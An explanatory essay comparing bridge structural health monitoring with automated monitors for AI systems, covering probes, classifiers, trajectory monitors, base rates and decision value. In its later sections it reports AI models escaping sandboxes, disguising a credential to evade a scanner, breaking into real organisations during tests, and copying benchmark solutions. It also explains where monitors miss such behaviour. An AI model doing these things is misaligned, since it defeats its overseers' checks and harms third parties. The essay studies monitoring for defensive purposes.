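# What structural health monitoring of bridges teaches about automated monitors for AI systems

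## How bridges and AI systems are monitored

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors installed on a structure, such as a bridge or tunnel, to measure it continuously or repeatedly and detect damage or changes in behaviour. Engineers have used it on large bridges since the 1990s, alongside the older practice of visual inspection. Similarly, an AI monitor is an automated system that examines an artificial intelligence model's inputs, internal activations, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the unsafe ones. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding agents, now run such monitors while their models are in use. Bridge operators started monitoring decades earlier and have documented dead sensors, missing data and alarms that nobody could fully explain.

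### One reading, from sensor to decision

Figueiredo and Brownjohn write in *Three decades of statistical pattern recognition paradigm for SHM of bridges* that "sensors cannot measure damage", which they define as a change in the material or geometry of a bridge's components that harms the bridge's performance or safety, now or later. Sensors measure only movement, strain, temperature or vibration. Engineers have to infer damage by comparing how the bridge responds today with how it responded when they believed it was sound.

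An alarm on the I-35W Saint Anthony Falls Bridge in Minneapolis shows the steps in monitoring. The bridge consists of two parallel concrete structures over the Mississippi, one for northbound traffic and one for southbound. *Ten-Year Review of Monitoring System on I-35W Saint Anthony Falls Bridge* (Brown, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) traces the alarm to an expansion joint, a gap that lets the deck lengthen and shorten, at the south end of the southbound structure. A displacement sensor there measures how far the deck has moved relative to its support four times a second.

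Much of that movement comes from heat. The software estimates the thermal part from nine thermometers inside the concrete at midspan and subtracts it. The rest is mostly the slow shortening of concrete as it shrinks and creeps under load. From this remainder the software computes a feature, a quantity that damage would probably alter. The feature here is the rate of shortening over a window of about two years. The software compares this rate with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour, extrapolated here from the first three years of data. If *m* is the rate the baseline predicts and *s* is the standard deviation of the scatter around the baseline, the acceptable band is *m* ± (0.1*m* + 3*s*). The edge of that band is the threshold, the reading at which the monitor raises an alarm.

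In July 2018 the rate left the band. The program should have emailed an alert, but a bug crashed it before it could. After a correction on 3 August the red flag appeared, and it stayed until 22 December 2019.

Engineers then had to decide what the alarm meant. Brown and colleagues found that the northbound bridge was behaving in nearly the same way but had triggered no alarm, because its baseline data had more scatter, which produced a wider band. The odd pattern had also followed a four-month gap in the data. Overall contraction was still slowing as expected, but more of it was occurring at the north ends of the two structures. The bridges may be "walking" towards the southern abutment, or the abutment itself may be moving or settling. The investigators confirmed neither explanation and proposed changes to the alarm rule. This roughly follows the recommendation by Bacha, Puppio and colleagues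 (2026), in *Dynamic Response-Based Bridge Monitoring and Structural Assessment*, that an alert should lead to inspection or further analysis and should not by itself be treated as a finding about the bridge's condition.

Another common feature is a bridge's natural frequencies of vibration, which fall when the structure loses stiffness but also when it warms. *Over 25-year monitoring of the Tsing Ma suspension bridge in Hong Kong* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bridge's vertical frequencies dropped by about 0.017 percent for each extra degree Celsius. To keep temperature out of the long-term comparison, the researchers used only readings taken between two and four in the morning, in spring, with the deck at 23 to 24 °C. From 2004 to 2022 the first four frequencies fell by about 0.0046 percent a year, roughly a quarter of the effect of one degree of warming, and the researchers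 judged the bridge to be in very good condition. Natural frequencies cover the whole structure, but they give little indication of where it has lost stiffness.

### Growth and limited adoption

Engineers tested bridges with instruments in the nineteenth century, and the term "structural health monitoring" (SHM) dates from the late 1980s. Hong Kong's Tsing Ma Bridge, which carries both road and rail, opened in May 1997 with what Zhang and colleagues call the first comprehensive SHM system. Engineers added satellite positioning (GPS) stations a few years later, bringing the system to 283 sensors of eight types. According to *Monitoring system for Tsing Ma Bridge*, Hong Kong's Highways Department wanted the system to keep traffic safe, protect a very large investment, make maintenance easier and check the designers' assumptions. Some later systems are larger, such as the one on Hong Kong's Stonecutters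 Bridge, which has 1,571 sensors.

Disasters sustained interest in monitoring bridges. The I-35W bridge collapsed on 1 August 2007, and its replacement opened just over a year later with more than 500 sensors, according to the University of Minnesota's *Monitoring system provides decade of data from I-35W bridge*. About 90 percent of the sensors survived the first ten years.

Aktan and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons from Bridge Structural Health Monitoring (SHM) and Their Implications* that SHM "did not become mainstream" in managing the safety of structures. They see widespread use only for operational safety and automated tolling on long-span bridges. A decade earlier, Webb, Vardanega and Middleton surveyed the literature in *Categories of SHM Deployments* and found very few systems that had clearly given a bridge's owner significant value. Most of the deployments they surveyed were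 meant to show that a new sensor could measure something.

Zhang and colleagues are more positive and describe SHM as increasingly common and effective on long-span bridges. The two views are compatible because Tsing Ma is a flagship bridge, while routine assessment of ordinary bridges still depends mainly on visual inspection. The United States alone has some 600,000 bridges, according to figures cited by Aktan and colleagues. The SHM record therefore contains plenty of evidence about how instruments and alarm rules behave, but far less about cases where an alarm demonstrably prevented a failure.

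### Monitors for AI systems

AI monitors can turn a signal into a decision in much the same way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which a second model repeatedly estimates, while an LLM is producing its answer, how likely the answer so far is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this signal falls below a threshold, and the operator can then halt the output, call on a stronger checker or bring in a person. The researchers set the threshold on labelled examples so that false alarms stay within a chosen limit. Their data contain both safe and unsafe cases, whereas the Minneapolis engineers had only a baseline from a single bridge that they presumed healthy.

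Developers monitor AI systems using different signals, the simplest of which is the input and output text. Llama Guard, for example, is an LLM trained to classify prompts and responses by type of hazard. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that such classifiers work with any model, even one that customers can reach only over the internet, but can use only text.

How well a text classifier works depends heavily on its fit to the task. The monitor of Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs when its checker was trained on the same kind of data as the test. It caught fewer than 80 percent when it used Llama Guard on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the LLM's own confidence in the words it produces, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30 percent,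 this signal caught around half of the wrong answers to mathematics problems, while a dedicated checker caught more than 90 percent. No choice of threshold makes up for a signal that carries little information about the failure, and Figueiredo and Brownjohn make the same point about sensors.

A probe takes its signal from inside the model. An LLM turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The plainest version multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and averages the result over all tokens:

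score = (1/*n*) Σ **w**·**x**ⱼ

Here **x**ⱼ holds the activations for token *j*, **w** holds the weights, and *n* is the number of tokens. The monitor converts the score to a probability and raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built more elaborate probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their best probes roughly matched a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's LLMs, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

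*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) rates probes lower, describing them as less accurate than LLM classifiers when used alone. Both papers suggest a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute examines every case and a more careful check examines the cases the first one flags. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe settles cases with very high or very low scores and sends the rest to an LLM. Sending 8 percent of cases to the LLM gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the LLM alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini.

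An LLM can also monitor an agent's actions. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, for instance by running commands and editing files. The full sequence of its steps on one task is called a trajectory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had an "auto mode" since March 2026. Before each action, a separate model reviews the conversation and judges whether the action matches the user's request, according to the documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). This model blocks actions that go beyond the task, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile content the agent came across. The same approach extends to written reasoning. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, the checker scored each step of a solution as the LLM wrote it.

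### Blocking and reporting

Auto mode can block an agent's action before it happens. According to The Decoder, the agent then looks for another way to do the task, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use raises alerts after the agents have acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, in its first five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security teams for review. Many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

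The main drawback of blocking is delay. Khatri's software for running probes on live models supports both inline and asynchronous probes. An inline probe makes the model wait for its result and can abort the request. The operator must decide in advance whether output continues unchecked (failing open) or stops (failing closed) if the probe runs out of time. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but it can only report, and by default it discards old readings when it falls behind.

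The Minneapolis system only reports; it sends emails, and people decide what to do. Its long-term check needs about two years of data for each calculation, which may suit concrete that creeps over decades but would be too slow for an AI agent that can delete files in seconds.

### Counting errors

Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real failures. The numbers below are invented.

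| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all checked cases in which the failure is present: 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 99 of 9,900, also 1 percent.
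- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real failures that it does not flag: 10 of 100, or 10 percent.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures: 90 of 189, or about 48 percent.

So a monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless case in a hundred can still be wrong in more than half of its alarms, because real failures are rare. Bayes' rule gives the exact share. Instead of the miss rate, some researchers report "power", the share of real failures that the monitor catches, which is 90 percent here.

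Filling in such a table requires a fixed definition of a "case" and knowledge of the truth about each case, and in practice both are often missing. A case may be a prompt, a whole trajectory or a week of bridge data, and the rates change with the choice. The red flag in Minneapolis, for example, has no obvious place in the table because the investigation never settled what caused the flag.

### Four failure patterns

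No published study appears to compare structural health monitoring and AI monitoring at length. The comparison is an analogy, so whether a lesson transfers has to be argued separately for each step of building and running a monitor. Four problems recur across these steps: rare failures, drift, false alarms and ignored alerts.

When failures are rare, the people who build a monitor have few examples to learn from. Bacha and colleagues note that labelled damage data from full-scale bridges are scarce, so many researchers train their models on simulations, laboratory tests or damage they inflict themselves. Rare failures also make a lack of alerts hard to interpret. OpenAI went five months without a top-level alert, but the alert count alone can't show whether the agents never schemed or the monitor missed their scheming.

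A monitor drifts when its readings change gradually for reasons other than the failure it is meant to detect. Some of the strain gauges in Minneapolis drifted although the structure had not changed, and the researchers stopped collecting data from them. Software does not age as gauges do, but the traffic it checks can change. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, so a monitor would probably also do worse if users gradually began writing longer prompts.

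False alarms waste attention and, if the monitor blocks what it flags, interrupt legitimate work, so both fields take them into account when setting thresholds. The Minneapolis researchers chose their long-term bounds to minimise false positives, and the Google DeepMind team gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless traffic in choosing its thresholds. For a given signal, setting the threshold to produce fewer false alarms also makes the monitor miss more real problems.

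A monitor that works can still fail if people ignore its alerts. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some developers switch the permission checks off altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

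## Choosing what to watch and what each alarm should trigger

Before engineers install sensors, they need to decide which failures the monitor should detect and what someone will do when it raises an alarm. Webb and colleagues found that many bridge projects skip this step. Engineers measure whatever seems sensible, leave interpretation for later, and then find they can learn very little from the data. Webb and colleagues recommend settling three questions in advance: what the owner needs to know about the structure, what the owner would do with that information, and whether existing sensors and methods can supply it. They consider it acceptable not to monitor a bridge if nobody can give a good reason to.

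### Matching sensors to failures

A bridge can fail in many ways, and any one sensor registers only some of them. *Value and challenges of structural monitoring for long-span bridges* (Foden and Zuker, 2023) recommends that the team designing an early-warning system list the ways the structure might fail. The team then checks, for each one, whether the installed sensors would register it and whether the reading would cross the alert threshold before any harm occurred.

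Sensors often fall short on this check because each one measures one quantity at one place. Foden and Zuker, who work for the engineering firm HNTB, compare this to looking at the world through a straw. They warn that sensors can create a false sense of security, particularly when an owner has installed them because a bridge has deteriorated or is behaving oddly. The owner may keep the bridge open partly because the readings are normal, but normal readings are evidence only about the failures that the sensors can detect. They therefore want engineers to read monitoring data alongside inspections, not in place of them.

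The timing part of the check can be hard to pass. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment on an old bridge awaiting demolition, in which researchers cut through half the cross-section of a girder. The bridge's first natural frequency changed by only 8 percent. In another study, temperature and humidity alone changed the first natural frequency by about as much. An owner who watched only that frequency would probably learn of a growing crack very late.

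Webb and colleagues consider it more feasible to look for specific kinds of damage. On London's Hammersmith Flyover, for example, engineers wanted to know the condition of the roller bearings and the prestressing tendons, the tensioned steel cables that keep the concrete in compression. They installed acoustic sensors to detect the sound of a wire breaking, along with displacement sensors, strain gauges and others. Between 2009 and 2012 they used the system to find several deteriorating bearings and the places where tendons were corroding. The weakness is that designers have to guess what will go wrong and where, so the result depends heavily on their experience with similar structures.

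### What bridge deployments look for

Webb and colleagues sort deployments into five categories and list 30 examples, many of which belong to more than one category. Few of the deployments they describe are meant to detect damage.

| Category | What the engineers do | Examples | Value to the owner, according to Webb and colleagues |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anomaly detection | Look for any change in the readings | 7 | None immediately, but may prompt an investigation |
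| Sensor deployment study | Try out a new sensor | 11 | None immediately |
| Model validation | Compare readings with a model of the structure | 22 | Little immediately; more useful to designers |
| Threshold check | Compare readings with a meaningful limit | 4 | Immediate |
| Damage detection | Determine the type, place, extent or rate of damage | 5 | Immediate, but extremely difficult to achieve |

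Only five of the 30 examples involve damage detection, and in one of those it was secondary to a sensor trial. The examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so they don't show how common each use is across all bridge monitoring. Webb and colleagues class the published work on both the Tsing Ma Bridge and the Minneapolis bridge as model validation. Model validation can improve future designs, but the owner of a finished bridge has already paid for a design that should be safe.

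The categories also help interpret claims about AI monitors. A study showing that a probe can read some property from a model's activations resembles a sensor deployment study. It may be good research, but a developer still has to establish which harmful behaviour the property reveals, how early it does so and what to do in response.

### Tying the alarm to an action

During the widening of Malaysia's Penang Bridge, engineers set limits on settlement and vibration to protect the existing structure. Surveyors recorded settlement, but nobody acted on the measurements. Some damage followed, and the bridge needed remedial work.

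Webb and colleagues hold that a threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to action. The first question, before choosing alert levels, is therefore whether any reading would change what the manager does. Webb and colleagues also hold that without a sound technical basis for the limit, the system is only anomaly detection, which warns that something, somewhere, may be wrong. Some owners use more than one level of alert. Foden and Zuker give the example of one level for minor departures from a trend and another for readings that require immediate review.

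### The value of a reading

Engineers can use decision theory to put a price on monitoring. Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM*, apply it to the Streicker Bridge, a real footbridge at Princeton University that researchers have fitted with sensors. In their scenario, which uses an invented accident and invented decision-makers, a truck hits the bridge's steel arch and causes either major damage or little to none. The manager can leave the bridge open or close both it and the road beneath it for about a month while engineers inspect the structure.

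Closing costs $139,800 whatever the bridge's condition. Leaving it open costs nothing if it is sound and $881,600 if it is damaged. Someone who cares only about the average cost should therefore close it when

*P*(damage) × $881,600 > $139,800,

which means when the probability of damage exceeds 0.16. Closing can be the right decision even when the bridge is probably sound, because a missed failure costs about six times as much as a needless closure.

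The value of information (VoI) is how much better the expected outcome of a decision is with the monitor's data than without it. Let *u*(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* before any data arrive, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be its expected utility after reading *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability density of that reading. Then

VoI = ∫ maxₐ *u*(*a*, *y*) *p*(*y*) d*y* − maxₐ *u*(*a*).

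The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after each possible reading, and the second is the result of choosing the single best action in advance. For one rational decision-maker the difference can't be negative, because they can still take the action they would have chosen without the reading. It is zero if no possible reading would change the decision. The formula leaves out the price of the system, which the owner has to compare with the VoI.

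In the Streicker case, a hypothetical perfect sensor gives an upper limit on what monitoring is worth. If the probability of damage after the collision is 0.5, an owner without data closes the bridge and pays $139,800. With a perfect sensor, she closes it only when it is damaged, at an average cost of $69,900, so the information saves her the other $69,900. At a probability of 0.16, an owner without data has no reason to prefer closing the bridge to leaving it open, and the sensor is worth the most, about $118,000. At a probability of 0.01, she would leave the bridge open anyway, and even perfect information is worth only about $7,400. A good monitor can therefore be hard to justify when failures are rare, unless they are very costly or the monitor covers many decisions.

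The same calculation would work for an AI monitor if a developer could estimate the losses from a needless interruption and from a missed failure. Losses from a missed failure are probably much harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a footbridge, because the agent can cause many different kinds of harm. But to make even rough estimates, the developer would have to state what the alarm is for.

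### When the owner and the manager disagree

The person who buys a monitoring system is often not the person who uses it. In a companion paper, also titled *Quantifying the benefit of SHM*, Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues give four reasons why two rational people might act differently on the same reading. They may start with different beliefs about the structure, interpret the data differently, expect different results from the same action, or attach different weight to the same losses. In the Streicker example, only the last reason applies. The owner and the manager agree on every fact and probability but differ in their attitude to risk.

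The owner is risk-neutral: to her, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $1 for certain. A risk-averse manager gives extra weight to large losses and closes the bridge once the probability of damage passes 0.09. A risk-seeking manager gives large losses less weight in proportion to their size and waits until it passes 0.53. If *O* stands for the owner and *M* for the manager, the value of the system to the owner becomes

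VoI(*O*|*M*) = ∫ *u*ᴼ(*a*ᴹ(*y*), *y*) *p*(*y*) d*y* − *u*ᴼ(*a*ᴹ).

The calculation uses the owner's utilities but the actions the manager would choose. The manager may not choose the action the owner would prefer, so the result can now be negative.

With a prior probability of damage of 0.5, the owner would close the bridge at a strain reading above 126 microstrain (millionths of the original length). The risk-averse manager would close it above −111. He closes the bridge more often than she would like, which makes the system less valuable to her, although in this example its value never becomes negative. The risk-seeking manager waits for a reading of 464, so between 126 and 464 he keeps open a bridge that she would close. If a reading in this range puts the probability of damage at 0.3, leaving the bridge open has an expected cost of about $264,000, nearly twice the cost of closing it.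 If both would have closed the bridge without data, such a reading leads the manager to take a risk that the owner doesn't want, and she would pay to stop him from using the monitoring system.

Verzobio and colleagues calculate that the value turns negative when the prior probability exceeds 0.48, and they illustrate this with a prior of 0.5. This doesn't quite fit their own formula. At 0.5, a manager with a threshold of 0.53 would leave the bridge open if he had no data, so monitoring could only change his decision by leading him to close it, which the owner would welcome. The figure of 0.48 holds if closing the bridge is the default. If the manager also decides what to do without data, the value becomes negative only above 0.53. Either way, accurate data can harm the person who pays for them if someone with a different attitude to risk decides what to do.

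### Single actions and whole trajectories

An AI monitor can cover individual actions well and still miss a failure that consists of many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned this from a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to the model. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits.

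In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and made the public submission. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

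The scanner had a clear target and an action attached to its alarm, and it worked the first time. But it checked single actions for one recognisable pattern, while the failure lay in what the sequence of actions was leading to. Foden and Zuker's straw analogy describes this gap fairly well. A bridge engineer would respond by adding sensors or using ones that cover a larger area. OpenAI responded by monitoring a larger unit, the trajectory.

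OpenAI first paused internal access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

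OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out, so whether the miss was minor depends on whether one judges the attempt or the result.

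The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI gives no catch rate, number of runs or count of false alarms. The model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because its behaviour varies at random and partly because the recreated environments are imperfect, so a run without an alarm could be one in which the model behaved well. The test also covers only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

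The pause puts the user in a position similar to the bridge manager's. OpenAI chooses the monitor, but a user who wants to finish a task may accept more risk than OpenAI would. By analogy with the Streicker case, the monitor could do harm if it led users to continue sessions they would otherwise have stopped, for instance because they trusted it to catch any trouble. OpenAI reports no evidence on whether this happens. A developer could reduce the risk by letting users dismiss only minor alarms and sending serious ones to a separate team.

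### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were a more basic failure of coverage, because mostly nobody was watching where they happened. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

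All the incidents occurred in exercises that asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

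Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these tests to measure what the models could do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It relied largely on the test environment's configuration for containment. The tests probably seemed safe to leave unwatched because their targets were fictional. Anthropic later acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

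The search also missed some runs with internet access, because the AI agent that selected the records to examine had overlooked them. Anthropic came across these runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. In September Anthropic reported that this two-stage search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is weak evidence about failures that leave no sign of internet access, since the first scan would have filtered them out.

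Anthropic also tested how its existing monitors would have handled the first three incidents.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | People using Claude for cyberattacks | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous actions that the user may not want | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
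| Offline monitor, which reports afterwards | Mainly sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | About 1% of actions flagged | Would have flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers look best, but they would have stopped the exercises because they detected hacking, which was the purpose of the exercises, and not because the model had moved from a fictional target to a real one. They responded to the instructions at the start, which asked for an attack. When Anthropic had them score only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each incident, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

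The other two monitors had different gaps. Anthropic suspects that auto mode let most of the research model's actions through because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor's instructions permitted. The offline monitor flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A list of failure modes and sensors would not have revealed that giving this monitor more data made it worse.

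Since then, Anthropic has built a classifier for this specific failure. It is designed to flag a model that is aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or that has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task, rather than pausing it so a person can decide whether it should continue, as OpenAI does, seems reasonable for a test that should have been sealed. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but they were built in response to those incidents, so this result gives little indication of how they would handle the next unfamiliar failure.

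### Misbehaviour that nobody has named

A list of failure modes can contain only failures that someone has thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tries to find the others by comparing groups of AI agents. A general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour may not be enough. In the paper's example, some agents on a coding benchmark searched a project's history for the published solution and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the search routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

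Hodoscope, their software, doesn't judge whether an action is bad. It breaks each trajectory into single actions, and an LLM summarises the purpose of each one without the details of the particular project. A second model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, which the software then places on a two-dimensional map so that similar actions lie close together. For each group *g* of agents, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each point *p* of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

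Δ*g*(*p*) = *f*g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *f*h(*p*)

Here *f* is a group's density, *K* is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every group *h* other than *g*. A high value means that one group takes a certain kind of action much more often than the rest. A person then reads a few of those actions and decides whether they are a problem.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the map showed an unusual cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was recovering the original code from the project's history, a previously unreported flaw in the benchmark. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent, and four other models also lost points. Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered known exploits on two other benchmarks. On all three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested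 order would reach a confirmed case within about four actions on average. Random sampling took between 6 and 91 actions, or 6 to 23 times as many.

In Webb and colleagues' terms this is anomaly detection, which they rate as having no immediate value to an owner, though it can still lead to a useful finding. On Italy's Musmeci Bridge, researchers testing a fibre-optic strain sensor noticed anomalous readings, and a visual inspection then found a crack in a concrete arch. Hodoscope similarly supplies candidates for inspection, many of which will be harmless differences in how agents work. It also needs a suitable comparison, because the subtraction removes any misbehaviour that every group shows equally often.

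Once a person identifies a new kind of misbehaviour, developers can add it to the list their ordinary monitors check. Zhong and colleagues tried this on one benchmark by adding examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of AI judges. The weaker judges became up to 6.5 percentage points more likely to rank a randomly chosen bad case above a harmless one.

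## Base rates and where to set the threshold

The person who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That probability is the monitor's precision, which depends on the base rate according to Bayes' rule.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of real failures that the monitor catches and *f* the false alarm rate. Of all the cases the monitor checks, a share *bd* are failures that trigger an alarm, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless cases that trigger one. Bayes' rule divides the first share by the sum of the two:

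precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

An equivalent form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of failure after an alarm = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*d* / *f*)

The ratio *d*/*f* is the likelihood ratio. If it is 20, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 20, whatever they were before. If it is 1, the alarm carries no information.

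Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, applies the rule to an imaginary city where drones photograph every building and software looks for damage. One building in 1,000 is damaged, and the software catches 98 percent of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. Among 100,000 buildings, it flags 98 of the 100 damaged ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so its precision is only 1.9 percent. Catching every damaged building would raise precision only to 2.0 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from sound buildings. By Plevris's formula, a precision of 90 percent would need a false alarm rate of about 0.011 percent, or one false alarm per 9,000 sound buildings.

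Plevris concludes that an alarm with a precision below 2 percent has practically no value to a decision-maker. This seems too pessimistic, because such an alarm would still be a good reason to inspect a building, though a poor reason to evacuate it. An inspector who visited only the flagged buildings would make 5,093 visits instead of 100,000 and still find 98 of the 100 damaged ones.

### False alarms on a healthy viaduct

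Yan (2026), in *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring*, measured a detector's false alarm rate on vibration recordings from the Chillon viaduct in Switzerland. The recordings were made in the spring of 2017, when the viaduct was in normal use with no documented damage. The detector learns the patterns in healthy recordings and scores each new recording by how poorly those patterns reproduce it. Yan set the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the median score of a separate set of healthy recordings. In the test, 23 of 4,136 recording windows scored above it, a false alarm rate of 0.56 percent, which is close to the 0.62 percent expected if the scores followed a normal distribution.

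Whether 0.56 percent is low depends on how often the monitor makes a decision.

| How often the monitor decides | Number of decisions | Expected false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Once an hour | 8,760 a year | 49 a year |
| Once a minute on one sensor | 1,440 a day | 8 a day |
| Once a minute on each of 11 sensors | 15,840 a day | 88 a day |

The last row matches Yan's design. Each window is one minute of data from one of the viaduct's 11 accelerometers, so the whole test covers little more than six hours of recording, and the figure of 88 a day is a rough projection. That figure also counts every flagged window as a separate alarm. A heavy truck might push several sensors over the threshold in the same minute, so the 23 false alarms could come from as few as three separate minutes. Yan doesn't report whether the false alarms clustered, and the stated margin of 0.2 percentage points was calculated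 as if the windows were independent.

How much the false alarms cluster would matter to the person on call. Yan proposes merging repeated alerts from the same bridge within six hours. If the false alarms were spread evenly, each six-hour period would contain about 22, and the bridge would be permanently on alert. If they came in a few short bursts, merging would remove most of them.

*Reducing false alarms in structural health monitoring systems by exploiting time information* (Kamali, Quqa and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from how often the owner will accept a false alarm. If the owner accepts one every *D* days and the system makes *h* decisions a day, the false alarm rate must not exceed 1/(*Dh*). With one decision a day and one false alarm accepted every 100 days, the limit is 1 percent. With 15,840 decisions a day and the same tolerance, the limit is about one in 1.6 million, nearly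 9,000 times lower than the rate at Chillon.

A detector's precision also depends on how common faults are in the test data. Yan also tested the detector on KW51, a railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, using recordings from before and after engineers strengthened some deficient connections. The precision was 99.7 percent, but 91 percent of the test windows came from before the strengthening. The detector caught 35 percent of those windows and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the others. If, for example, only one window in 1,000 came from a deficient bridge, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3 percent.

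### An AI agent's actions

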